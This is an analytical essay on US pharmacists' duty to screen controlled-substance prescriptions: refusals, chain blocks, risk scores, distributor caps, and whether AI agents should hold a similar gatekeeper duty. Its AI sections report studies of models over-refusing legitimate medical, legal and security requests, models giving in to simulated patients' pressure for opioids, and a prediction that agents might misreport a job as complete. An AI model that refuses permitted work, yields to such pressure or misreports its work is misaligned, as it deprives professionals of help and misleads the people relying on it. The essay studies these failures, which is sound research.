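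Complaints have the same weakness. The American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM) collects reports from people who had trouble getting buprenorphine. According to ASAM's *Reports of Refusals to Fill Buprenorphine Prescriptions Hits New High* (2024), reports of refusals reached a record while the total number of reports fell. That could mean pharmacists were refusing more often, or only that different people were filling in the form. Human Rights Watch interviewed patients with chronic pain for a 2018 report, but the report was mainly about doctors who had reduced or stopped patients' medication. Accounts like these can show how a refusal happens, but they can't establish how common refusals are.

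Few studies have measured what happens to patients after a refusal. In Hendy's survey, 47 people had gone without buprenorphine for a week or more. Trull and colleagues cite a study of 13,375 people starting buprenorphine, nearly 30% of whom changed pharmacy at least once. Changing pharmacy was associated with more week-long gaps in treatment, which put patients at risk of opioid-related harm. Some may have changed because a pharmacy refused them, but others may have moved house.

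The closest evidence for pain patients concerns prescriptions that doctors stopped writing. Psychiatric News' *Risk of stimulant use rises after opioid deprescribing* describes a study of 300 adults on long-term opioids for pain who had at some time used opioids without a prescription, or used cocaine or methamphetamine. More than half lost access to their prescribed opioids, and the risk of stimulant use rose afterwards. A patient refused by one pharmacist can try another, so the harm may be smaller, but it could be similar if every local pharmacy refuses.

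### How much is due to the pharmacist's duty

Some shortages result from drug enforcement rules other than corresponding responsibility. Wholesalers have to report suspicious orders to the DEA, and many cap how much they will supply to a pharmacy. Pharmacists interviewed for *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access* mostly couldn't predict when they would reach the cap. One, at a chain store in West Virginia, said a distributor had stopped supplying controlled drugs without warning. A Texas pharmacist limited out-of-town prescriptions to keep enough for regular customers with cancer. Several pharmacists felt they had to put patients in pain ahead of patients with an addiction.

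Opioid painkillers are also subject to production quotas. According to Pain News Network's *U.S. Drug Shortages Reach Record Levels*, the DEA has cut the supply of oxycodone by more than 68% and hydrocodone by nearly 73% since 2015. The professional society for hospital pharmacists says that recent quota changes and rationing by suppliers after the opioid settlements have made shortages worse. The quotas and the wholesalers' thresholds would remain even if Congress abolished corresponding responsibility.

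Other obstacles are more clearly connected with the duty. The distance between a patient and a telemedicine prescriber can trigger a warning in the pharmacy's software, which can delay a prescription or lead to a refusal, according to *Early findings on home delivery of buprenorphine and retention in treatment*. In a survey of 102 pharmacists that Trull and colleagues cite, nearly three-quarters said they were not at all likely to fill a buprenorphine prescription from an out-of-state practitioner. Doctors interviewed in Philadelphia for *Opportunities to enhance retention on medication for opioid use disorder* said that one pharmacy had objected that a patient lived outside the town limits. Others had refused prescriptions because the instructions told the patient to cut the film containing the drug, which is a normal way to adjust the dose.

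*Walgreens Settles DOJ Prescription Opioid Lawsuit, Likely at $350 Million*, from Filter, a magazine critical of drug enforcement, argues that patients often can't avoid raising red flags. As opioids become harder to get, more people have to travel far or see several doctors, and both make pharmacists suspicious. The article has no data on how often this happens, but the Gulf Med patient whom other pharmacies had already turned away is a plausible example.

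USC Mann's *Despite Relaxed Prescribing Rules, Opioid Addiction Treatment Still Hard to Find*, a university's account of a national study, puts more of the blame on the law. The researchers found that buprenorphine was most widely available in the states with the least restrictive monitoring programmes. The article also reports that some pharmacies stock the drug but won't dispense it because they fear breaking the rules on checking that prescriptions are valid. The comparison between states suggests that strict monitoring reduces availability, but states with lighter monitoring may also have more prescribers or less hostility to addiction treatment.

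Evidence also suggests that pharmacies and clinics turn patients away even without this duty. *Barriers to Buprenorphine Dispensing by Medicaid-Participating Community Retail Pharmacies* found that in 2019, 80.4% of the pharmacies that dispensed opioids to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, also dispensed buprenorphine. The rate was similar for varenicline, a stop-smoking drug that is much less regulated and stigmatised. Some pharmacies may therefore lack buprenorphine for ordinary commercial reasons.

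Doctors' offices turn patients away too. In *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids* (Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues, 2019), researchers phoned 194 Michigan clinics, pretending to seek an appointment for a mother who took opioids for back pain. All were accepting new patients, but 79 (41%) would not take her. Clinics have no corresponding responsibility, although their doctors are answerable for what they prescribe.

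Pharmacists also refuse opioid prescriptions in other countries, where the American regulation does not apply. *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids* surveyed 598 pharmacists. Those in three states said that when a monitoring database raised an alert, they refused to supply the drug in about 14 to 16% of cases, on average. In Western Australia the figure was 3.5%. The pharmacists were estimating from memory, and some of the refusals were no doubt justified.

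The duty probably causes some over-refusal, especially of new patients and patients with distant doctors, but none of this research isolates how much. Willett's 2026 ruling may offer a way to find out. It raised what the DEA must prove against pharmacies in the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) and left the law unchanged elsewhere. If fear of the DEA is a major cause of refusals, they should become less common in those states than in neighbouring ones, provided that pharmacists hear about the ruling and expect it to last.

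### Decisions made at head office

Sometimes the pharmacist at the counter has no say in whether a prescription is filled. *When arbitrary policies collide with patient care*, published by the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, describes the case of Aaron Newcomb. Newcomb, a specialist in family and addiction medicine, worked at a health centre in a small community in southern Illinois. Patients phoned his office to say that their pharmacy, part of a national chain, would no longer fill his prescriptions. A letter from the chain confirmed that it would not fill any he wrote for controlled substances.

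Newcomb's patients couldn't easily go elsewhere because, according to the practice's lawyer, other local pharmacists didn't want to risk a DEA investigation. Newcomb and the lawyer sent the chain data on his prescribing and explained how he treated pain and addiction. The chain questioned his buprenorphine doses and his use of a less common form of the drug. After months of letters, he got a video meeting to discuss the medical details. A little over a week later, the chain lifted the block, which had lasted six months.

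This is one side's account, and it doesn't name the chain, but it illustrates how a block differs from a pharmacist's refusal. A pharmacist who turns away one of Newcomb's patients has seen the prescription and can ask about it. The block stopped every controlled-substance prescription he wrote, including those for patients who had been stable for years.

Pharmacy chains also have good reason to block doctors. The government faulted CVS for dropping Target's block on Howard Diamond, and its settlement with Walgreens requires the chain to keep a blocking system. A chain that blocks too few doctors risks another lawsuit, while blocking an honest doctor mostly harms that doctor's patients. Newcomb had a lawyer and the support of two state medical societies and the AMA, but he still needed half a year to reverse the decision. A doctor without that help might never get a hearing.

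Pharmacy chains have also set fixed limits on dose or duration. In 2016, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain advised doctors to avoid, or carefully justify, raising the daily dose to the equivalent of 90 mg of morphine or more. James Madara, then the AMA's chief executive, complained in a letter to a Georgia legislator that chains had turned such figures into rules. He said pharmacists had refused valid prescriptions for people who had chronic pain or cancer or were in palliative care, but added that this had "not necessarily been the norm".

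A fixed dose limit is easy to apply and to show to an investigator. But the 1971 rule has no maximum dose, and a high dose can be legitimate for someone who has taken opioids for years.

### Doctors' objections to pharmacists' questions

The AMA objects to some of the questions pharmacists ask, as well as to their refusals. Under a policy it adopted in 2023, "inappropriate inquiries" about the reasons for a prescription, the diagnosis or the treatment plan count as interference with the practice of medicine. *Investigating pharmacists' refusal to fill valid physician orders* (O'Reilly, 2025) reports that AMA delegates returned to the subject in 2025 after complaints from eye doctors in New Jersey. A pharmacist there had refused to fill a prescription for a rosacea cream because it was "outside the prescriber's specialty". The doctor had prescribed it because rosacea can lead to inflamed eyelids.

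Corresponding responsibility can't explain that refusal, because it applies only to controlled substances. It could explain other refusals the New Jersey doctors complained about, which involved sedatives and anti-anxiety drugs. The resolution argued that pharmacists have neither the training nor the licence to diagnose patients or override a doctor's judgement, and that their refusals delay necessary treatment. Timothy Hayes, the Texas pharmacist, made much the same argument to the Fifth Circuit in 1979, without success.

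Pharmacists answer that the law leaves them no choice. In the American Pharmacists Association's *Pharmacies dispense opioids but not buprenorphine*, a speaker named Freeman describes pharmacists' task as "making decisions that balance access with corresponding responsibility". Gulf Med lost its registration over doubts that its pharmacists would have had to resolve by asking doctors about their treatment plans. The word "inappropriate" in the AMA's policy implies that some questions are acceptable, but a pharmacist can't tell in advance which ones a doctor will resent.

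The AMA's argument is strong when a pharmacist accepts that the doctor is treating the patient but prefers another treatment. It is weaker when the pharmacist doubts that the doctor is treating the patient at all, because the 1971 rule makes that the pharmacist's responsibility. But the pharmacist may need to ask the same question in both situations, such as why the dose is so high.

The AMA also wants to require pharmacies to either fill a valid prescription or immediately refer the patient to another pharmacy and tell the doctor. This would spare patients from phoning one pharmacy after another. But the duty would apply only to valid prescriptions, and a pharmacist who refuses usually doubts that the prescription is valid. A referral could also count against the patient, since the DEA has treated an earlier refusal as a red flag. The second pharmacist would need to know why the first one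 refused, because a doctor's failure to explain the dose should raise suspicion but a lack of stock should not.

AMA delegates agreed in June 2026 to press the Justice Department to rely on state medical boards' definitions of the practice of medicine when it investigates whether a prescription had a legitimate purpose, according to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026). They also agreed to ask the department to identify more clearly the factors it considers. Clearer criteria might help pharmacists as well as doctors, because a pharmacist's liability depends on whether the doctor's prescription was valid.

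### Rules meant to protect access

In 2015, Florida's pharmacy board adopted a rule to reduce unnecessary refusals. A pharmacist who doubts that a controlled-substance prescription is valid must try to contact both the patient and the prescriber before refusing it on that ground. The pharmacist may check the monitoring database instead of making one of the two contacts. The rule makes an immediate refusal harder to justify, but it doesn't require anyone to fill a prescription.

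The rule hasn't made prescriptions easy to fill in Florida. In the 2024 telemedicine survey, 15 of 33 Florida patients had problems, the highest rate of the five states, compared with 50 of 227 in Ohio. The Florida sample is too small to judge the state by, and things might have been worse without the rule. The rule also doesn't address lack of stock, which was the most common problem in the survey and a severe one in the South Florida audit.

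Two states have acted against dose limits. Under a 2024 Minnesota law, a pharmacist may not refuse an opioid prescription "solely" because it exceeds a predetermined dose. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that generally prevents fixed dose guidelines from determining how opioids are prescribed, dispensed or paid for. It leaves treatment decisions for chronic pain to the prescriber, but has pharmacists dispense in accordance with their corresponding responsibility, citing the federal regulation. Both laws leave room for the pharmacist's judgement. In Minnesota, for example, a pharmacist who is uneasy about a high dose can still refuse if there is a second reason, such as a distant address.

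When the CDC replaced its guideline in 2022, it removed the specific dose thresholds from the main recommendations and warned against treating those recommendations as inflexible standards. That took away the official basis for many fixed limits. But the guideline is advice to clinicians, so a pharmacy chain can keep its limit unless state law forbids it.

Federal agencies have also tried to reassure pharmacists. Hendy and colleagues quote a statement by the DEA and the Department of Health and Human Services that people who need buprenorphine should be able to get it "without undue delay". Pharmacists may find this hard to rely on, because the regulation and the penalties haven't changed. The AMA wants a firmer commitment and, according to Mega Doctor News' *AMA Adopts New Public Health Policies to Improve Health of the Nation*, will campaign for state and federal authorities to stop applying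 red-flag and suspicious-order designations to orders for approved addiction medicines. This would address both pharmacists' fear and wholesalers' thresholds. It would also make diversion of buprenorphine harder to notice, so the case for it depends on whether diverted buprenorphine does less harm than untreated addiction.

Shipping buprenorphine to patients avoids the local pharmacy. In the telemedicine survey, 59% of patients said they would be interested in this, though 20% worried that the medicine might not arrive. Only 4% already received it that way.

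Some patients, including Edith Fuog, have sued pharmacy chains under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A chain can respond that it refused because of the dose and would have refused anyone else with the same prescription, disabled or not. The patient can reply that people who need high doses for years are nearly all disabled, so a dose limit mostly excludes disabled people.

That reply is likely to be stronger against a fixed limit than against a pharmacist who phoned the doctor and remained unconvinced, because only the pharmacist considered the patient's circumstances. But even a patient who wins may not cost the chain much. Under the disability act's rules for private businesses, patients can get a court to order a change of policy, but they can't recover damages.

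## Software that screens prescriptions and AI models that screen professionals' requests

Software now does part of the judging that the 1971 rule requires of pharmacists. When a pharmacist looks up a patient in a state's monitoring database, the screen often shows a risk score above the list of prescriptions. Distributors use automated limits on how much of a controlled drug a pharmacy can order. Outside pharmacy, AI models sometimes refuse requests from the doctors, lawyers and security engineers who use them.

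### How an overdose score is calculated

The most widely used scores come from Bamboo Health's NarxCare. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US monitoring programmes have adopted it. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score, a number from 0 to 999 meant to indicate a patient's risk of dying from an accidental overdose.

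Bamboo Health published technical documentation in September 2023. According to Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, the score comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

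Here the *x*s are the facts and the *b*s are the weights. The facts include the patient's total opioid dose over the past year and the past two years, the number of prescriptions above a daily dose equivalent to 120 mg of morphine, and how many different prescribers and pharmacies the patient has used. The company set the weights by comparing more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses with 500,000 patients there who had received controlled substances but had not died this way. The two groups were matched by age and gender.

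The score therefore estimates the danger to the patient, not whether the prescription is valid. A woman with cancer and an old back injury might get a high score because she sees three specialists and takes a high dose, even though all her prescriptions are valid. Someone who buys a first prescription from a corrupt doctor to resell the pills might get a low score.

### How accurate the scores are

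Bamboo Health reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that three-quarters of the people the model flagged had the outcome. Wang and colleagues combined this with the company's figure for recall, the share of actual cases that the model flagged, to get an F1 score of 0.65. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so recall must have been about 57%. By the company's figures, the model therefore missed about 43% of cases.

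Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this performance from the published description, using California's monitoring database and a national set of insurance claims. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32. Neither adding information about patients' neighbourhoods nor using more complex models, such as neural networks, was enough to match the original performance.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a fair test of NarxCare, because neither dataset recorded overdose deaths. In the California data, they counted patients as having an opioid use disorder if they received medication for it, which only about 1% did. A model that flagged patients at random would have a precision of about 0.01, so low precision figures are unsurprising. In the claims data, they used diagnosis codes for opioid-related harm, which were much more common. NarxCare may also use undisclosed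 inputs or processing steps. Wang and colleagues claim only that outsiders can't check NarxCare's scores, not that the scores are wrong.

Precision might also fall below 0.75 in a pharmacy because overdose deaths may be rarer there than in the company's training data, which contained about one for every 100 other patients. If the company measured precision on data with those proportions, a flag raised the odds of an overdose death from 1:100 to 3:1, a factor of 300. If only one in 1,000 of a pharmacy's patients would die of an overdose, a flag that raised the odds by the same factor would be right about 23% of the time.

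McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies of the score, all using a small group of patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score was somewhat predictive, and predicted about as well as simpler methods based on red flags. As of 2023, nobody had tested whether showing the score to doctors and pharmacists prevented overdoses or changed how many prescriptions they refused.

The Veterans Health Administration evaluated its risk model, STORM, much more thoroughly. Its developers tested the predictions on more than 1.1 million patients, nearly everyone the agency had prescribed an opioid in 2010. Researchers then used randomised designs to study what happened when clinicians used the model. The developers found that STORM predicted less well for older, non-white and female veterans. McElfresh and colleagues found no public analysis of this kind for NarxCare, so nobody outside the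 company could tell whether NarxCare had the same problem.

### Which patients get high scores

Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that scores like these are probably too high for several groups. These include women and racial minorities with complex pain, people who are poor, uninsured or live in rural areas, and people with other disabilities or illnesses, including addiction. The published inputs give this argument some support, because a patient with several illnesses will usually have several prescribers, and one whose local pharmacy keeps running out of a drug may have to use several pharmacies. Wang and colleagues do not list race or income among the inputs, so any effect on racial or income groups would have to be indirect, and its size is unknown without an analysis by group.

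Pendo and Oliva (2025) propose challenging such scores under disability law, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, which some patients have already used against pharmacy chains. A patient would probably have to show that the score contributed to the refusal, which is difficult if the pharmacist also had other reasons.

Bamboo Health's marketing materials partly answer these criticisms by describing the score as only for "raising awareness" and not a basis for clinical decisions. If pharmacists treated it that way, an inflated score would do little harm. But McElfresh and colleagues point out that the company's user guides recommend particular actions for particular ranges of scores. A pharmacist worried about the DEA may also find it hard to ignore a high score.

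The company's 2023 documentation answered some of the complaints about secrecy. A year earlier, the California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022), which strongly supports monitoring databases, had asked the state for more information about the scores. Regulators have not resolved the remaining complaints. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease or condition as a medical device, but according to Wang and colleagues, tools like NarxCare have gone on sale without the agency's review.

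### Limits on what pharmacies can order

A pharmacist who decides that a prescription is valid may still be unable to fill it because the distributor won't send the drug. In March 2022, three distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal and McKesson, agreed to settle most of the thousands of opioid lawsuits brought by state and local governments. According to AmerisourceBergen's *U.S. Opioid Settlement Injunctive Relief* (2022), the new terms took effect that July for every retail pharmacy customer, including chains and mail-order pharmacies.

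In the settlement, the distributors agreed to use data-based thresholds for ten years to detect suspicious opioid orders. The thresholds must account for a pharmacy's own ordering history and that of customers in similar regions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A news summary from the National Criminal Justice Association describes algorithms that cap how much of a controlled drug a pharmacy can sell in a month. Before the settlement, a pharmacist could explain a surge in demand and still get the drug. Afterwards, the caps seemed more rigid, and supplies stopped without warning. The settlement forbids distributors from telling pharmacies what their thresholds are.

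These limits apply to a pharmacy's total orders and don't take individual prescriptions into account. Suppose a hospice opens near a small pharmacy and its patients' prescriptions use up the month's supply of morphine by the 20th. The pharmacist then can't fill the next patient's morphine prescription, even if it is valid and the pharmacist has resolved every doubt about it. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a crooked pharmacy to order just below it, but it also prevents an honest pharmacy from planning ahead.

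Most of the evidence that the limits have reduced supply comes from pharmacists' accounts. Ilisa Bernstein of the American Pharmacists Association told reporters that the controls had created "havoc" for some pharmacies. Fortune (2023) reported that pharmacists sometimes had to send patients to look for a pharmacy that had not reached its cap, but could not establish how the thresholds affected the large chains. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that some pharmacies had become hesitant to order and dispense buprenorphine. None of these accounts gives the number of valid prescriptions that went unfilled, and manufacturing quotas and drug shortages were also restricting supply.

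### How often AI models refuse legitimate requests

Developers train AI models to refuse some harmful requests, but the models, like pharmacists, sometimes refuse legitimate ones. Four studies from 2026 give some idea of how often this happens.

*HealMed* (2026) asked four proprietary models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested one Anthropic model on eight sets of medical and biological questions.

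In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers counted vague or watered-down answers as refusals too.

| Study | Models | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | GPT-4o | 0.44% |
| | GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 0 to 0.06% |
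| *HealthBench-Psych* | Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 0.5% |
| | The other models | 0% |
| Campbell and colleagues | Three models from 2024 | 12.2% |
| *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* | Claude Fable 5 | 8.0% to 99.4% on five of the eight sets |

Whether Fable 5 refuses a request seems to depend more on its subject than on whether it is medical. The model answered nearly all the mental-health conversations but refused many questions about basic science, such as how drugs act on receptors. It also refused almost every case involving an inborn metabolic disease. These were test questions rather than a sample of doctors' work, so the percentages don't show how often it refuses doctors' requests. But a doctor trying to diagnose a child with one of those diseases would probably have got no help from it.

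Claude Opus 5 refused only ten of the mental-health conversations. The refusals were concentrated among questions about psychiatric medication and requests about a patient's care written as if by a clinician, but ten refusals are too few to establish a pattern.

In the security competition, the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into, and none of those about reading logs. Defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary, which is one reason the models refused so many of the defenders' requests. Campbell and colleagues tested older models, so the overall refusal rate may not apply to current ones.

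### Claims of professional status

A model may respond differently to someone who appears to be a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental-health cases, each written in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative and the patient. Each model answered five questions about each version three times, for a total of 35,055 answers. Many models gave clinicians something more like a colleague's opinion, and gave relatives and patients simpler and more hedged advice.

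The clinician's version referred to "this patient", used the clipped style of a medical chart and named the diagnosis. The models may have been responding to any of these cues. The prompt didn't include the statement "I am a psychiatrist", so this wasn't a test of a bare claim.

When people do state their authority, it can count against them. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Judging by these percentages, only about 6% of requests mentioned either, and people may do so mainly when their request sounds dangerous. To check, the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the claim of authority, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may accept it the next time.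 Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to associate claims of authority with attempts to deceive them.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found something similar in criminal law. The study tested four small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Three of them, Llama, Gemma and Apertus, refused more often when the prompt described the sender as a lawyer, and on average more often still when it described the sender as a supreme court. The fourth, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of 1,000 requests when the prompt didn't describe the sender, and adding a description made little difference.

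*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) tested models on questions related to eating disorders and found that false claims of professional authority made some models more accommodating and others more restrictive. A model that accepts claims of authority may give a patient with an eating disorder advice that is safe only for a clinician, while one that rejects them may refuse to help a real clinician.

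A bare claim is weak evidence because dishonest users can make it as easily as honest ones. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the content of the request instead. The framework would weigh how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how harmful the attack could be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things and how technically complex the task is. This may work for computer code, but it is less useful for prescriptions because a corrupt doctor's order can have the same content as an honest doctor's.

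### Whether models notice an improper order

No published study appears to have given AI models a mixture of valid and invalid prescriptions and counted their mistakes. The closest evidence comes from *SycoEval-EM* (2026), in which patients in simulated emergency consultations pressed 19 models for treatment they didn't need. The models gave in to requests for opioids for back pain in 27.2% of 475 consultations. They gave in more often to requests for antibiotics (37.9%) and brain scans (44.0%).

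The models varied widely. GPT-5 never agreed to prescribe opioids or antibiotics, but it agreed to 52% of the requests for scans. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to 12% of the requests for opioids and 68% of those for scans. A model that resists pressure for opioids may still give in to other requests. The models also played the role of the doctor, while a pharmacist has to consider whether the doctor is at fault.

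*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) comes closer to checking a professional's decision. Models reviewed recommendations of the kind made by molecular tumour boards, groups of specialists who use genetic information about a tumour to choose cancer treatments. The models had trouble with recommendations that the evidence only partly supported and that needed review by a qualified person. They could wrongly reject such a recommendation or approve it without the necessary caveats. A flagged prescription also falls between clear approval and clear rejection until somebody has made inquiries.

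False records are another difficulty. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found that made-up medical evidence often misled models, and it found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers. An agent that checked prescriptions against charts might therefore have approved the ones written by Bernard Shelton, the Michigan doctor whose charts were falsified.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat professionals

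OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Models should also follow relevant professional norms. A user's profession is part of the context, so it can inform the answer.

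In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version dated 27 October 2025, authority depends on a person's position in the system, so a doctor and a patient using the same application have the same authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds the application, then those of the user. A hospital that built its own application could still tell the model that its users were clinicians. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2026 text with an older one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

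Under the October 2025 version, the model should also usually assume good intentions and help if a user's intent was unclear and no other rule forbade the answer. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking users to clarify their intent. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice, which suggests that OpenAI has kept roughly the same approach.

OpenAI's rule is almost the opposite of what the DEA expects from pharmacists, who must ask when they are in doubt. The rule makes some sense for a chatbot, because a dishonest user can give an acceptable answer. A pharmacist can check the answer against the monitoring database or phone someone else.

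The 2026 text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. The model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. This guidance favours deferring to the user within firm safety boundaries. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

Anthropic decides in advance which organisations can use a less restricted model. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

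Under this arrangement, the company doesn't have to rely on what a user claims in a conversation. The arrangement resembles DEA registration, which shows that a doctor may prescribe but not that a particular prescription has a legitimate purpose. An employee of an approved laboratory could still make an improper request. The arrangement also doesn't help the family doctor, lawyer or engineer whose organisation works in neither field.

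### Which findings apply to agents

Nearly all the AI research described here concerns models that answer requests rather than act on them. The medical and legal studies counted refusals or examined advice, and no model in the simulated consultations could send a prescription. Campbell and colleagues also studied replies to single messages. They predict that refusals would do more harm in an agent, because there may be nobody available to reword the request and the agent could report the job complete while leaving a system exposed. They also worry that agents might refuse more because their standing instructions will often mention what they are authorised to do. They did not test either prediction.

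OpenAI's Model Spec covers actions as well as answers, but it describes only intended behaviour. NarxCare provides a score, but a doctor or pharmacist makes the decision. Of these systems, only the distributors' limits have a record of acting on professional orders, since they can automatically stop a pharmacy's supply. But they do not assess individual prescriptions, and they are not AI agents that follow a principal's instructions.

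## Whether the pharmacist's duty fits an AI agent

Drug law makes pharmacists answerable for the purpose of the orders they carry out, which doesn't settle whether lawmakers should treat AI agents the same way. In their workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues don't mention pharmacists. Legal writers have compared pharmacists with chatbots that give the public advice about drugs, but they relied on a different duty, which is to warn patients about dangerous combinations. An argument from corresponding responsibility might run as follows:

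1. Licensed professionals sometimes give unlawful orders.
2. Whoever carries out the order can often detect this.
3. Making that party answerable prevents harm that penalties on the professional alone do not.
4. The cost of wrong refusals is tolerable.
5. An AI agent resembles the pharmacist in the relevant ways.

If all five are true, there is a good case for giving AI agents a similar duty.

Lawyers call this kind of duty gatekeeper liability. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defined it as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation from wrongdoers. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing it. First, there must be serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter. Second, private parties must lack enough reason to prevent it on their own. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing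 to stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers would prefer to go elsewhere. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, such as patients with valid prescriptions.

### Bad orders and the chance of noticing them

Professionals sometimes give unlawful orders, as Bernard Shelton's prescriptions show, but they may do so very rarely. In the earlier invented example, 1% of prescriptions were invalid, and one in twelve flagged prescriptions was actually invalid. If only 0.1% of a law firm's instructions were unlawful, about one in 112 flags from the same screen would be correct. Checking could still be worthwhile if the harm were serious enough, but not for minor breaches of paperwork rules.

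Court cases such as Timothy Hayes's make bad orders look easier to detect than they are, because investigators pursue the obvious ones. Still, a gatekeeper who stops only the obvious ones can prevent a lot of harm, since some of them come from very large operations.

An AI agent can also detect some unlawful orders outside medicine. Suppose a lawyer tells an agent to move $40,000 from a client's trust account to the firm's own account. This is routine if the firm has earned that amount in fees, but otherwise it is theft, and the agent may be able to check the invoices. An engineer's instruction to file a bridge inspection certificate is harder to judge, because the agent can't see whether anyone inspected the bridge.

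### Whether a second answerable party prevents harm

In a dissertation chapter, Huang sets out the economic case for gatekeepers. Offenders consider both the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Heavier fines cost the state little, but they can't take more than the offender owns. Imprisoning offenders and detecting more of them are both expensive. The state therefore enlists gatekeepers, who can notice misconduct early and refuse to help with it.

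*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) objects that gatekeeper liability rules are "difficult if not impossible to justify" to policymakers wary of adding liability. Supporters must show that gatekeeper liability, combined with penalties on individuals and their companies, deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives.

The pharmacy record doesn't show this. Criminal penalties for doctors didn't deter Shelton, who prescribed huge quantities for years. But pharmacists had a duty to refuse invalid prescriptions throughout that time, and presumably some pharmacist filled his.

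One alternative is to sue the clinic or law firm that uses the AI agent. Participants in the Cambridge workshop disagreed about how well this would work. Insurers would pay many of the claims, so liability would make users more careful only if insurers could price the risk accurately or help reduce it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that insurance doesn't seem to have improved practices in cybersecurity, which may be a similar field.

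Another difficulty is Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers can't get round the gatekeeper. A pharmacist controls access to oxycodone because a patient with a prescription usually can't get the drug lawfully unless a pharmacist dispenses it. Most AI agents control nothing comparable. If an agent refuses to send a corrupt doctor's prescription, the doctor can send it by hand, ask the receptionist to phone it in or switch to a model that doesn't check. The refusal would seriously hinder only someone who needed automation to operate on a large scale.

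### What wrong refusals cost

An agent's mistaken refusals also do less harm than a pharmacist's, because the agent is easier to bypass. A patient may go home without her medicine if a pharmacist refuses to fill the prescription, but a doctor whose agent refuses to send it can usually send it another way. This will be harder if practices stop employing the people who used to do the agent's work.

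The audits and surveys don't show how many valid prescriptions go unfilled or what happens to the patients, so it is hard to say whether the harm from pharmacists' refusals has been tolerable. According to the American Medical Association's *Reference Committee B (A-26)*, delegates voted in June 2026 to work with pharmacies covered by the national opioid settlements to get data on refusals and the reasons for them.

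Banks, which must screen customers for money laundering, show how refusals can multiply. Huang explains that a bank benefits from being slightly stricter than its rivals, because suspicious customers then go to the rivals. The rivals then become stricter too, and all the banks end up screening more than is good for society. Some banks have left Caribbean countries altogether, and people who already struggled to get a bank account are worse off. AI developers might compete in the same way to avoid suspicious users, although they would also lose paying customers.

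The workshop participants also worried that refusing a lawful request makes an agent less useful without making anyone safer. They thought perfect enforcement can be a mistake too, since people resent it even for laws they support, such as traffic laws. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, whose rarely enforced rules could suddenly matter much more.

If agents aren't meant to obey every law perfectly, somebody has to decide how much leeway each law allows. Pharmacists have some room to decide this case by case. For example, they can phone about a missing detail instead of sending the patient away.

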